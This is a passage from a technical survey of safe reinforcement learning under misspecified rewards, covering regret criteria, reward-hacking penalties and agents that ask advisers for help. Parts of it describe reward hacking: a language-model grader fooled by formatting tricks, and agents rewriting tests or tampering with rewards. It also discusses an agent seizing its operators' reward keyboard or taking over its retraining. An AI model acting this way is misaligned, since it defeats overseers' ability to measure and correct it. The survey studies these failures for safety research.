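The log contains ordinary responses rather than best-of-N winners, so the rule reweights them. If a fraction F of the starting model's responses score lower than a logged one, best-of-N makes that response about N · F^(N−1) times as likely. For N = 256, a response in the middle of the ranking gets a weight near 0, and one that beats 99.9% of the others gets about 198. A separate estimate of the reward reduces the noise. The rule then computes a lower confidence bound on the improvement for each candidate N and picks the N with the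 highest bound. If no bound is positive, it keeps N = 1, much as high-confidence policy improvement keeps the old policy.

The certificate applies to the logged reward, which is the true reward when the log records whether each answer to a mathematics problem was correct. If a company logs clicks instead, the certificate covers only clicks. The scoring model only ranks the responses, so a bad one makes best-of-N less useful but doesn't invalidate the certificate.

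The guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of logged responses grows. In the hardest test, the scoring model was so poor that N = 1 was the best choice for the starting model, Qwen3.5-4B. Always using N = 256 lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The rule, set to allow a 5% failure rate, chose a harmful N in 14% of runs and lowered accuracy by 0.19 points on average. At N = 256, the 3,973 logged responses carried only as much information as about 25 equally weighted ones.

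A simpler version without the separate reward estimate did harm in 1% of runs, but its caution reduces the gains when best-of-N works well. With a good scoring model and a weaker starting model, it gained 16.2 points, compared with 20.6 for the main version and 23.7 for always using N = 256.

Rare disasters remain a problem because the log may not contain them. In the bandit, a log of 3,973 actions has a 96% chance of containing no c, and so no record of c's true reward. A designer who considers only N up to 256 would still be safe, because c could then be at most 256 times as likely as before. If the candidates also included N = 1,024, the rule could approve a choice that lowers the true reward.

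### What the penalty costs

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a penalty that holds a model near its starting point also limits what it can learn. They instead penalise the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the proxy return changes when the model's parameters change. This favours broad maxima over sharp peaks, which are probably errors in the proxy if similar responses have similar true rewards.

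The experiments used small Qwen 2.5 models trained with each type of penalty. The first two rows of the table show win rates against reference responses, and the other rows show accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Task and model size | Starting model | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-feedback-style training, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
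| Human-feedback-style training, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, rule-based check, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, language model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The third row supports the case against the KL penalty, since training worked better without one. But in the last row, where a language model graded the answers, the unpenalised model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In similar runs with a smaller model, the grader wrongly rewarded excessive brackets and invented formatting tags. The KL penalty prevented the collapse in accuracy, and the gradient penalty worked even better.

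The gradient penalty does not guarantee performance at least as good as the baseline. Its supporting theory assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose among discrete words. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the penalty could encourage reward hacking if the proxy has a broad maximum where the true reward is low.

Developers differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Those reports date from 2025 and concern openly released models, so they are weak evidence of how developers train the leading models of late 2026. Wang and colleagues still present the penalty as standard for training on human feedback.

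Agents that use tools can exploit a reward in more ways than chatbots can. Wang and colleagues give the examples of rewriting tests, tampering with rewards and exploiting programming interfaces or logs, and they argue that exploitation shifts towards manipulating the environment as models become more capable. A KL penalty is the same for one of these exploits as for a harmless action that is equally rare under the starting model.

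## If several rewards could be the true one, which guarantee should be made robust?

KL and χ² penalties limit how far a policy moves from the baseline. A designer who can say what the proxy might have got wrong can instead list several reward functions and assume that one of them is the true reward. For example, the designer of the traffic system might be unsure how much a minute on an on-ramp should count compared with a minute on the highway. A policy's regret and its gain over the baseline then depend on which reward in the set is the true one.

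Minimax regret picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret:

min over π of max over R in the set of [ J(π*_R, R) − J(π, R) ]

Here π*_R is the best policy under R. Max-min improvement picks the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the baseline:

max over π of min over R in the set of [ J(π, R) − J(π_b, R) ]

Petrik and colleagues used the second formula with uncertain transitions instead of uncertain rewards. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) points out how closely max-min improvement is related to minimax regret. The first becomes the second if the baseline is an ideal policy that gets the highest possible return under every reward.

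If the true reward is in the set, both calculations give bounds that hold for it. A worst-case regret of 3 means the policy's true regret is at most 3, and a worst-case gain of 1 means its true gain over the baseline is at least 1.

### Two rewards and three policies

Suppose the true reward is either R₁ or R₂, and three policies are available.

| Policy | Return under R₁ | Return under R₂ | Worst-case regret | Worst-case gain over baseline |
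|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| X | 20 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 14 | 1 |

Minimax regret picks X, which scores at most 3 points below the best policy but may score 2 points below the baseline. Max-min improvement picks Y, which scores 1 point above the baseline under either reward but may score 14 points below X.

Now suppose X scores 2,000 under R₁ and −1,000 under R₂. Minimax regret still selects X, because X's worst-case regret is 1,006 and Y's is 1,994. But under R₂, X scores 1,005 points below the baseline. Minimax regret gives a point lost in a disaster the same weight as a point of missed gain, so it would select Y only if X scored below −1,988 under R₂. Max-min improvement still selects Y.

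Randomising helps a little. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that when either of two options could be the better one, minimax regret always mixes them. If X can beat Y by a and Y can beat X by b, playing X with probability a/(a + b) gives the smallest worst-case regret, ab/(a + b). In the original example, the designer plays X 82% of the time and the worst-case regret is 2.5. In the changed example, the designer plays X 66% of the time, and under R₂ the mixture still loses about 668 points against the baseline.

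Minimax regret also depends on which other policies are available. If the original example also includes a policy Z that scores 0 under R₁ and 20 under R₂, and the designer must choose a single policy, the worst-case regrets become 17 for X, 14 for Y and 20 for Z. The choice switches from X to Y, even though Z has the highest worst-case regret of the three. Max-min improvement compares each policy only with the baseline, so adding Z does not change the scores of X and Y.

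### Savage's rule and Bewley's

Leonard Savage described minimax regret in 1951, in a review of Abraham Wald's book on statistical decisions. Savage considered a person who must act without knowing the state of the world, such as someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The loss, or regret, from an act is the difference between the most that any act could have earned in the actual state and what the chosen act earns. When the true reward is unknown, each possible reward function is a state of the world.

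Savage thought that an individual could always assign probabilities to the states and so didn't need minimax regret. A group whose members disagree about the probabilities might need it. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, note that Savage suggested the criterion without endorsing it. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, justifies it on the simple grounds that the chosen action stays as close as possible to the best one whatever the state turns out to be.

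Max-min improvement is close to a rule that the economist Truman Bewley proposed in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) for people who cannot settle on one probability distribution and regard a set of them as possible. Under this rule, which Bewley called the inertia assumption, a person leaves the status quo only for an alternative with a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) expresses the underlying comparison as a formula: one option is at least as good as another if the smallest difference in expected utility across the set is at least 0. Max-min improvement maximises this smallest difference, taken over rewards instead of probability distributions.

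*Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000) describes two consequences of Bewley's rule. The more distributions someone regards as possible, the fewer alternatives beat the status quo. And if several alternatives beat it, the rule doesn't determine which one to choose. Max-min improvement selects the one with the largest guaranteed gain.

### An apprentice that can surpass the expert

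Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, applied max-min improvement to learning from an expert. The expert's policy π_E is the baseline. Nobody knows the true reward, but the designer can list k features of a situation that matter, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The true reward is a weighted average of them:

R(s) = w₁ · φ₁(s) + … + w_k · φ_k(s), where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1

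The set of possible rewards contains one reward for every choice of weights. Let μᵢ(π) be the average amount of feature i that policy π collects, with later steps discounted as in J. For each reward, the return of π is then the average of these amounts, weighted by that reward's weights.

Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game. The apprentice chooses a policy, an imaginary opponent chooses the weights, and the apprentice's score is its gain over the expert. The value of the game is

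v* = max over π of min over w of Σ wᵢ · ( μᵢ(π) − μᵢ(π_E) )

The opponent's best reply is to put all the weight on the feature where the apprentice does worst compared with the expert, so the value v* is positive only if some policy beats the expert on every feature. It is never negative, because by von Neumann's minimax theorem the value stays the same if the opponent chooses first, and the apprentice could then play the best policy for the known weights, which is at least as good as the expert's.

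Solving the game directly is impractical because the apprentice has too many policies to choose from. The MWAL algorithm (Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning) instead starts with equal weights and runs for T rounds. In each round, it computes the best policy for the current weights and compares it with the expert on each feature. It then shrinks every weight, more so for features where the policy is further ahead of the expert, and rescales them all. Features where the policy lags behind the expert therefore get more weight in the next round. After the last round, the apprentice picks one of the T policies at random and follows it throughout.

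The proof uses a regret bound to obtain a baseline guarantee. In each round the apprentice plays the best policy for the current weights, so its gain under those weights is at least v*. The opponent's rule for updating the weights has low regret, so the apprentice's average gain under the changing weights exceeds its average gain under any fixed weights by at most an error of order √(ln k / T). The final policy therefore gains at least v* minus that error under any fixed weights, including the true ones.

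With an exact planner and complete recordings, the theorem gives

J(π, R) ≥ J(π_E, R) + v* − ε with probability at least 1 − δ

after 40.5 · ln k / ε² rounds and 18 · ln(2k/δ) / ε² recorded runs of the expert. For 10 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 9,300 rounds and 10,800 recordings. Because of the logarithms, 1,000 features would require only about 28,000 rounds and 19,000 recordings.

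Syed and Schapire tested the algorithm in a small driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. An earlier method that matches the expert's features reproduced whatever the expert did.

| Expert | Expert's collisions per second | Earlier method | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast but careless | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Slow, and trying to crash | 2.23 | 2.23 | 0 |

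MWAL drove as fast as the careless expert but had fewer than half as many collisions. It drove faster than the destructive expert and never left the road. The improvement came from the designer's knowledge that speed is good and collisions are bad.

### Asking about rewards until the regret is small

Minimax regret is useful in practice even when the initial set of possible rewards is large. Regan and Boutilier start with upper and lower limits on the reward of each state-action pair, compute the minimax-regret policy, and ask the user questions that shrink the set.

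Computing the minimax regret policy is difficult. The paper's method first finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret against a short list of rival policies, each paired with a reward. It then searches the whole set of possible rewards for the reward and rival that give this policy the largest regret, adds that pair to the list, and repeats until no pair gives a larger regret than those already listed. The search takes far longer as the number of states grows, so the paper also uses a faster approximation, whose average error in the minimax regret was well under 10% in its tests.

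In each question, the user says whether the reward of one state-action pair is at least the midpoint between its current limits. To choose the pair, the method multiplies the gap between the limits by how often the current policy, or its strongest competitor, visits the pair. The user therefore rarely gets questions about situations that neither policy reaches.

Fewer than 100 questions on average reduced the worst-case regret to 0 on 20 random decision processes with 50 state-action pairs each. The policy was then provably optimal, although 68% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. In a simulated problem of dividing computing resources between servers, with 900 state-action pairs, the worst-case regret was almost 0 after 200 questions about only 12% of the pairs. When Regan and Boutilier instead used maximin, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case return, the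 questions covered 68% of the pairs and the policies were worse.

These results require people's answers to be correct. Regan and Boutilier mention that people may confuse a state's immediate reward with its usefulness for reaching other good states, but their method does not correct for this. Marklund and colleagues showed that the same confusion can produce the worst possible policy.

Later work tried to speed up the calculation. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) searches only among policies that are optimal for some reward in the set. There are usually too many of these as well, so *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011) adds and removes policies during the questioning.

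### Goal misgeneralisation

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers a designer who knows the true reward but not which situations the agent will meet. In its example, a mouse earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top left corner in nearly all training mazes, so a mouse that learns to go to that corner does almost as well in training as one that learns to find the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse that learned to go to the corner still runs there skilfully, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

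Let α be the share of training mazes in which the two goals lead to different behaviour, and let returns lie between 0 and 1. By Theorem 1, if training only gets within ε of the highest average return, and α is at most ε, it may produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly. If the goals conflict in every maze after deployment, and pursuing the wrong one there can reduce the return by more than C, this policy's regret can exceed C.

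By Theorem 2, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible has a regret of at most ε on any mix of mazes. This holds because the policy sees the maze, so one policy can be optimal in all of them and the smallest worst-case regret is 0. In the example with X and Y, the agent can't see whether R₁ or R₂ is the true reward, so some regret is unavoidable, and minimax regret involves trading a loss under one reward against a loss under the other. When the agent can see the maze, minimizing worst-case regret doesn't require accepting a disaster in one maze for a gain in another.

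The experiments compared ordinary training on random mazes with methods that keep a store of mazes where the agent's regret is high and train on those more often. In the most advanced method, called ACCEL, the program also edits stored mazes to create similar ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three tasks:

- **Cheese in the corner.** Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%.
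- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese usually lies on a dish, and the wrong goal is to reach the dish. Ordinary training succeeded from about 1%. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion training steps helped less than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.
- **Keys and chests.** Each key opens one chest, and only chests earn a reward. Training mazes mostly have few keys and many chests, so an agent may learn to collect keys for their own sake. Ordinary training needed a share of about 10% here too.

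With exact regrets, ACCEL succeeded in all three tasks even when only one training maze in 100,000 separated the two goals. But computing exact regrets requires knowing the best possible return in each maze. The usual estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved there, which is too low if the agent has never done well. On the keys and chests task, ACCEL did worse with that estimate than ordinary training did. If no training maze separates the goals, ACCEL succeeds only if its edits can create one that does.

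Maximin training failed completely because the program that selected the mazes filled most of its store with unsolvable ones. Every policy has a return of 0 in an unsolvable maze, but also a regret of 0, so a program that selects mazes with high regret leaves these out.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward signal in the rare mazes and acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong there. If the reward is a proxy, regret is highest where the agent could earn a high proxy return but does not yet do so. This includes hidden exploits, so the same method could find an exploit and train the agent to use it.

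### A set that is too wide

A cautious designer might include every reward that seems remotely possible. But if the baseline is already optimal under even one of them, max-min improvement can guarantee a gain of only 0. Suppose a third reward gives the baseline 5 and both X and Y 4. Switching to X or Y would lose a point under that reward, so the criterion keeps the baseline.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves a version of this for decisions about individuals, such as whether to give a treatment. If the evidence doesn't settle whether a change would help or harm a certain group of people, the best rule keeps the baseline decision for them. This is similar to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worst case, where the only guaranteed gain was 0.

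Syed and Schapire describe how this can happen to the apprentice. If the designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, the list has to include it with both signs, so any change in the feature counts as a loss under one of them. If every feature appears with both signs, v* is 0 and the apprentice imitates the expert, including the expert's crashes.

Minimax regret fails in a different way, because it can barely distinguish between policies. In a bandit with 100 actions, where the true reward of each action could be anything from 0 to 1, a policy that always plays the same action has a worst-case regret of 1, since that action might be worth 0 and another might be worth 1. Choosing among all 100 actions at random lowers the worst-case regret only to 0.99. Random choice therefore minimizes worst-case regret, even though it uses nothing that went into the baseline. Everitt and colleagues'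 result on corrupt rewards is the general form of this problem. It shows that no policy's worst-case regret is less than half the worst policy's.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem also affects training. Once an agent can't reduce its largest regret any further, a program that selects the highest-regret situations keeps choosing the same ones, and learning stops even though the agent could still improve in others. With the paper's refined criterion, the agent continues to improve in those other situations.

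Assigning probabilities to the rewards is a compromise between a wide set and a narrow one. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) maximises either the average return or the average gain over a demonstrator in the worst few per cent of cases. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) observes that measuring the gain over the demonstrator makes it riskier to enter situations that the demonstrator never visited.

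The choice then depends heavily on the probabilities. In the example where X scores 2,000 or −1,000, suppose the designer compares average gains in the worst 5% of cases. If R₂ has a probability of 5% or more, X's average gain is −1,005 and the designer picks Y. If R₂ has a probability of 1%, X's average gain is 1,395 and the designer picks X, accepting a 1% chance of scoring −1,000.

### A set that omits the true reward

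Neither certificate applies if the true reward is missing from the set. Suppose the true reward assigns −100 to Y and 5 to the baseline. Max-min improvement with only R₁ and R₂ still picks Y and certifies a gain of 1, but Y is actually 105 worse than the baseline.

If some reward in the set is close to the true one, the certificates are only weaker, as with a single proxy whose error is small. If the error is at most ε everywhere, the slack in Syed and Schapire's theorem grows by 2ε. If the driving features leave out pedestrians, and hitting one has a true reward of −100, then ε is at least 99 and the slack is at least 198 points, whereas the listed features can never change the return by more than 2.

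### When the status quo is poor

The main argument for minimax regret is that max-min improvement gives too much weight to the existing policy. Suppose the existing policy scores 0 under R₁ and 6 under R₂, and the only alternative scores 1,000 under R₁ and 5.9 under R₂. Max-min improvement keeps the existing policy because the alternative would be 0.1 worse if R₂ were the true reward. Minimax regret almost always plays the alternative.

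*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) gives a political example. A planner knows each person's welfare under the current policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and who would vote for a proposed replacement, but not how much anyone would gain or lose. Even if 99% of people favour the proposal, their gains might be tiny and the other 1% might lose everything. Under maximin, the planner therefore keeps the current policy whatever the vote. Max-min improvement gives the same result because the planner knows what the current policy is worth. Under minimax regret, the planner adopts the proposal if the share of people in favour is larger than average welfare under the current policy. For example, 31% support is enough if average welfare is 0.3, but more than 90% is needed if it is 0.9.

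This objection is strongest when the possible loss is small. A designer can address it by choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret among those that lose at most a fixed amount against the baseline under every reward in the set. With a limit of 2 points and no randomising, the designer would choose X in the original example and Y in the version where X could lose 1,005.

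## What if a single mistake cannot be undone?

A designer can limit how much a new policy may lose relative to the baseline, but the learner then has to predict its losses before it acts, which it often can't do in an unfamiliar environment. One wrong action may lead into a trap, a situation where no later action can restore a good return. The UCRL2 bound excludes traps by assuming a finite diameter, and the bounds for episodic problems rely on a restart after each episode.

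### Two worlds that look the same

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses an example with two actions to show why an assumption of this kind is necessary. In one world, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other world, a and b swap roles. The learner doesn't know which world it is in and can only find out by acting.

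Suppose the learner takes action a first with probability p, and a wrong first action loses the reward of all T steps. Its expected regret is then at least (1 − p)T in the first world and pT in the second. These add up to T, so the regret is at least T/2 in one of them, and no learner has sublinear regret in both. Over 1,000 steps, a learner that chooses its first action by a coin flip has an expected regret of 500 in each world. One that always starts with a has a regret of 0 in the first world and 1,000 in the second.

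As in Everitt and colleagues' mirror worlds, the learner can still avoid any loss relative to the baseline by keeping it. If a third action, the status quo, always earns 0.5 and changes nothing, sticking to it has a regret of 0.5T in both worlds.

Some definitions of regret avoid the problem by comparing the learner only with the best policy from its current situation, so a trapped learner has no further regret. Kosoy points out that, for sufficiently general classes of environments, algorithms with sublinear regret in this sense eventually enter every trap they encounter.

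### Curiosity without limit

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a similar result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, for a standard that also doesn't count past mistakes. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment a computer program could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current situation. If no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever, then for any given event, an asymptotically optimal agent eventually either causes it or loses the ability to cause it. When that event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself.

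Under the stricter version of asymptotic optimality, an agent must try every plan infinitely often if it has endless opportunities to do so. To prove this, suppose the agent has tried some plan n times and never tries it again. Another possible environment matches everything the agent has seen, but in that environment one more attempt brings maximal reward forever. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart and has to become optimal in both, so it must try again. The same argument applies after every attempt. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

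The theorem gives no estimate of how soon this happens, and it doesn't apply to agents that weigh the likely gain from an experiment against the risk. Such an agent may reasonably stop exploring. For example, one of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly, but he never tested it.

Even an entirely correct reward would not be enough to prevent a disaster, because the agent can make an irreversible mistake while exploring.

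### When no single decision matters much

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a condition that removes this difficulty. A setting is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. Those periods must be much longer than the time it takes to collect new feedback and retrain the system. A regret bound for a system that keeps learning while in use is then sufficient, because it limits average regret.

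The three-action bandit meets this condition over a long enough run, because UCB1, given the true reward, earns about 168,000 points in 100,000 rounds despite occasionally playing c. Suppose instead that playing c once permanently sets the reward to −100. UCB1 begins by trying every action, so it would play c within the first three rounds and end with about −10 million points.

Low stakes give designers time to notice bad results and change the feedback before the losses add up, but they do not correct a wrong reward. Designers lose that time if a system can do lasting damage quickly, for instance by taking control of the process that retrains it.

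### Delegating to an adviser

In Kosoy's two-world example, one demonstration from someone who knows the safe action would be enough. Delegative reinforcement learning builds on this idea. At each step, the agent either acts or lets an adviser choose the action, and it observes what the adviser does. (The other papers in this section call the adviser a mentor.)

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each specifying the transition probabilities and the adviser's policy, and drops those that become too improbable. At regular intervals, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it delegates to the adviser.

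Kosoy makes two assumptions about the adviser. The adviser never takes an action that reduces the return achievable in the long run, and takes an optimal action with a probability of more than ε in every state. As long as the true hypothesis stays on the list, the agent therefore never enters a trap by its own choice. With N hypotheses, A actions and a discount factor γ close enough to 1, its regret on the scale of J is at most

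C · [ N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1) ]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

where C is a constant and t measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be. The number of delegations grows only as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring the other factors, that means about 10 delegations for an agent that plans roughly 10,000 steps ahead and 100 for one that plans 100 million steps ahead.

But the other factors are large. With 10 hypotheses, 4 actions, ε = 0.1, t = 10 and C = 1, the regret bound falls below 0.1 only when the agent plans about 3.5 trillion steps ahead.

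This bound measures regret against the optimum, so the agent can do much better than its adviser. In an ordinary bandit, which has no traps, even an adviser who picks actions at random meets the assumptions.

The theorem allows the dynamics to be unknown but not the reward, since all hypotheses share one given reward function. If that function is a proxy, the theorem bounds proxy regret, and the adviser has to meet both assumptions under the proxy. Some protection can remain, because the check before each action depends on what the adviser might do and not on the reward. An adviser who avoids traps under the true reward therefore keeps the agent out of them too. But the agent may still spend all its time on something worthless. In the three-action bandit, c is not a trap and the baseline policy occasionally plays it. With that policy as the adviser and a large enough γ, the agent could settle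 on c.

### Disasters the adviser cannot prevent

An adviser who never loses long-run value is hard to find when a disaster is already on its way, because every wasted step carries a risk. Kosoy has also proved a regret bound for this case, which is called catastrophe mitigation. The model divides states into safe, dangerous and corrupt. In a dangerous state, a catastrophe may strike at any step with a small probability δ, and the adviser's choices may also do lasting harm at about that rate. The adviser has to meet the original standard only in safe states.

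Kosoy's example in effect describes a disaster that someone can stop by entering a secret code of n binary digits. Confirming a wrong code triggers the disaster. The adviser types and deletes digits at random but almost never confirms a wrong code. The agent has a short list of candidate codes, so it can type each one and leave the confirmation to the adviser.

For n = 30 and δ = 1/n⁵, someone who knows the code faces a risk of about one in a million. The adviser alone would need on the order of a billion steps, and the disaster would almost certainly happen first. The agent's chance of failure goes to 0 as n grows, but the bound on it shrinks only as n^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.43 at n = 30 and doesn't fall to 0.1 until n = 10,000.

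This regret bound holds even if the reward signal is wrong in corrupt states, because the hypotheses have to assign the same rewards only outside those states. The bound does not cover errors in the reward for ordinary states.

Kosoy's "Hippocratic principle" sets a lower standard: the agent must only do no worse than one that always delegates. This is a baseline guarantee with the adviser as the baseline. An agent that delegates everything satisfies it under any reward, but an agent that acts for itself needs some further reason to expect that its actions are no worse under the true reward. In the code example, the principle requires almost nothing, because always delegating ends in disaster anyway.

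### Avoiding what has never happened

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the assumption of a short list of hypotheses. Its agent considers a countable set of models of the world, which can include every model that a computer could simulate. The agent takes the most probable models until together they account for a fraction β of its belief, then follows the policy with the best worst-case return across those models. It asks the adviser to act when a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the adviser would do clearly better, or when the worst-case return of every policy is 0.

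They prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually at least matches what the adviser would collect, and that the probability of asking the adviser goes to 0. This baseline guarantee holds only in the limit, with no bound on how long it takes to get there. It applies to the reward the agent observes, so it doesn't carry over to the true reward when the two differ. It also compares the agent and the adviser from the agent's current situation, so an agent that had already ruined everything would satisfy it if the adviser could do no better from there.

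A separate theorem about unprecedented events shows how the agent avoids traps. Let E be an event that hasn't happened yet, such as a nationwide power failure. One model in the agent's set matches the true world exactly until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. No observation made before E can distinguish this model from the true one. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, and any action that causes E has a worst-case return of 0, so the agent chooses another action or asks the adviser.

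The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own action is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the model's initial probability. If w is one in a million, keeping that risk below 1% requires β = 0.99999999. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even be able to recognise it, but a computer must be able to detect E within the limits set for the agent's models.

This second guarantee still holds when the reward is misspecified, because its proof doesn't rely on the observed reward being the one people care about. It is neither a regret bound nor a comparison of returns, and it covers only first occurrences. In the three-action bandit, once an adviser following the baseline policy has played c, playing it again is no longer unprecedented.

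The exception for the adviser's own actions is also wider than it looks. In another example from Cohen and Hutter, the adviser chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns more. Let E be the moment when an outside observer becomes 99% sure that the choices are biased towards heads. However high β is, the agent eventually prefers heads often enough that E is certain to happen. Yet by the theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent almost never takes the step that causes E. So the adviser usually takes that step, after the agent's choices have made the observer almost 99% sure.

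Cohen and Hutter also consider an agent that might seize the keyboard its operators use to enter its reward. A pessimistic agent would allow for the possibility that its reward really depends on the operators' satisfaction, and seizing the keyboard looks bad under that model. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and recommend taking the worry more seriously than this answer to it. Their agent is an idealisation that takes too much computation to run except with very simple models.

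An earlier agent from Cohen and colleagues, called Mentee, has the same kind of baseline guarantee but no theorem about unprecedented events. It leaves exploration to the adviser and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. It was tested in a 10-by-10 grid with traps where an agent loses 30 points per step forever, with an adviser that avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher on average than both the adviser and three asymptotically optimal agents, while asking for help in about 7% of steps. It can still enter a trap if it acts on a bad generalisation from what it has learned.

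### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give a guarantee with explicit rates for an agent that can ask an adviser for help. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe then, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it at every step. They define regret as the adviser's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The adviser need not be optimal, so this is a guarantee that the agent does no worse than a baseline, up to some slack.

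They first prove that help alone isn't enough. If the adviser's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks for help in a share of steps that shrinks toward zero has a worst-case regret that approaches 1. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. With 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, the agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. If each wrong guess carries an average risk of one in 40,000, the agent's chance of surviving is about one in 80,000, while the adviser is certain to survive.

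The positive result also assumes that the adviser's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn, and that an action the adviser takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent runs a standard learning algorithm to predict the adviser's action. It then checks the earlier situations in which it asked for help and the adviser took that action, and if none is close enough to the current one, it asks for help. The learning algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and checking the distance limits how dangerous each can be.

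*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), extends this to decision processes with traps and infinitely many states. The adviser and the agent start in the same state and run separately. If the adviser reaches a good state and the agent falls into a trap at the first step, this definition of regret includes the agent's loss at every later step.

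Suppose a single number, such as temperature, describes each situation, and let T be a million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 32 mistakes, each of which shifts the probabilities of later states by at most 0.001, so the total shift is at most 0.032. Since a shift can affect the reward at every remaining step, the agent may lose about 0.032 × 1,000,000 = 32,000 of a possible million points.

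With n numbers instead of one, total regret and the number of requests for help are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Dividing them by T gives the average loss per step, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of steps in which the agent asks for help.

| Numbers describing a situation | Average loss and share of requests after a million steps | Steps until both fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
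| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large and suggest that starting with recorded data could help. Their method also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. In practice, this requires reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem.

The agent in both papers never observes a reward and learns only from the adviser's actions, so its behaviour can't depend on a proxy reward. The bound in the second paper holds for every reward function between 0 and 1, so it is a baseline guarantee under the true reward, even if nobody can write that reward down. As with UCRL2, the possible loss grows with the range of the true rewards. Because no reward guides the agent, it has no incentive to do better than the adviser.

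### An adviser who is not safe

These baseline guarantees are only as good as the adviser. Suppose the adviser has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step. It then has a 37% chance of avoiding one for 10,000 steps and about a 0.005% chance of avoiding one for 100,000 steps. Over the longer period, an agent certain to cause the catastrophe would have a regret of only 0.00005. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have an adviser who is almost always safe, and that if there is none, it may be better to abandon the application.

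An adviser who is safe in ordinary circumstances may not be safe in the ones an agent creates. For example, a surgeon who takes over from a machine halfway through an unfamiliar operation faces a situation that the surgeon's own methods would never have led to. The theorems assume that the adviser still behaves well in such cases.

Asking advisers what they would do demands less of them than asking them to approve the agent's plans. Cohen and colleagues note that people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, even if they could not recognise the danger. Such a person can give safe demonstrations but would judge the agent's proposals poorly.

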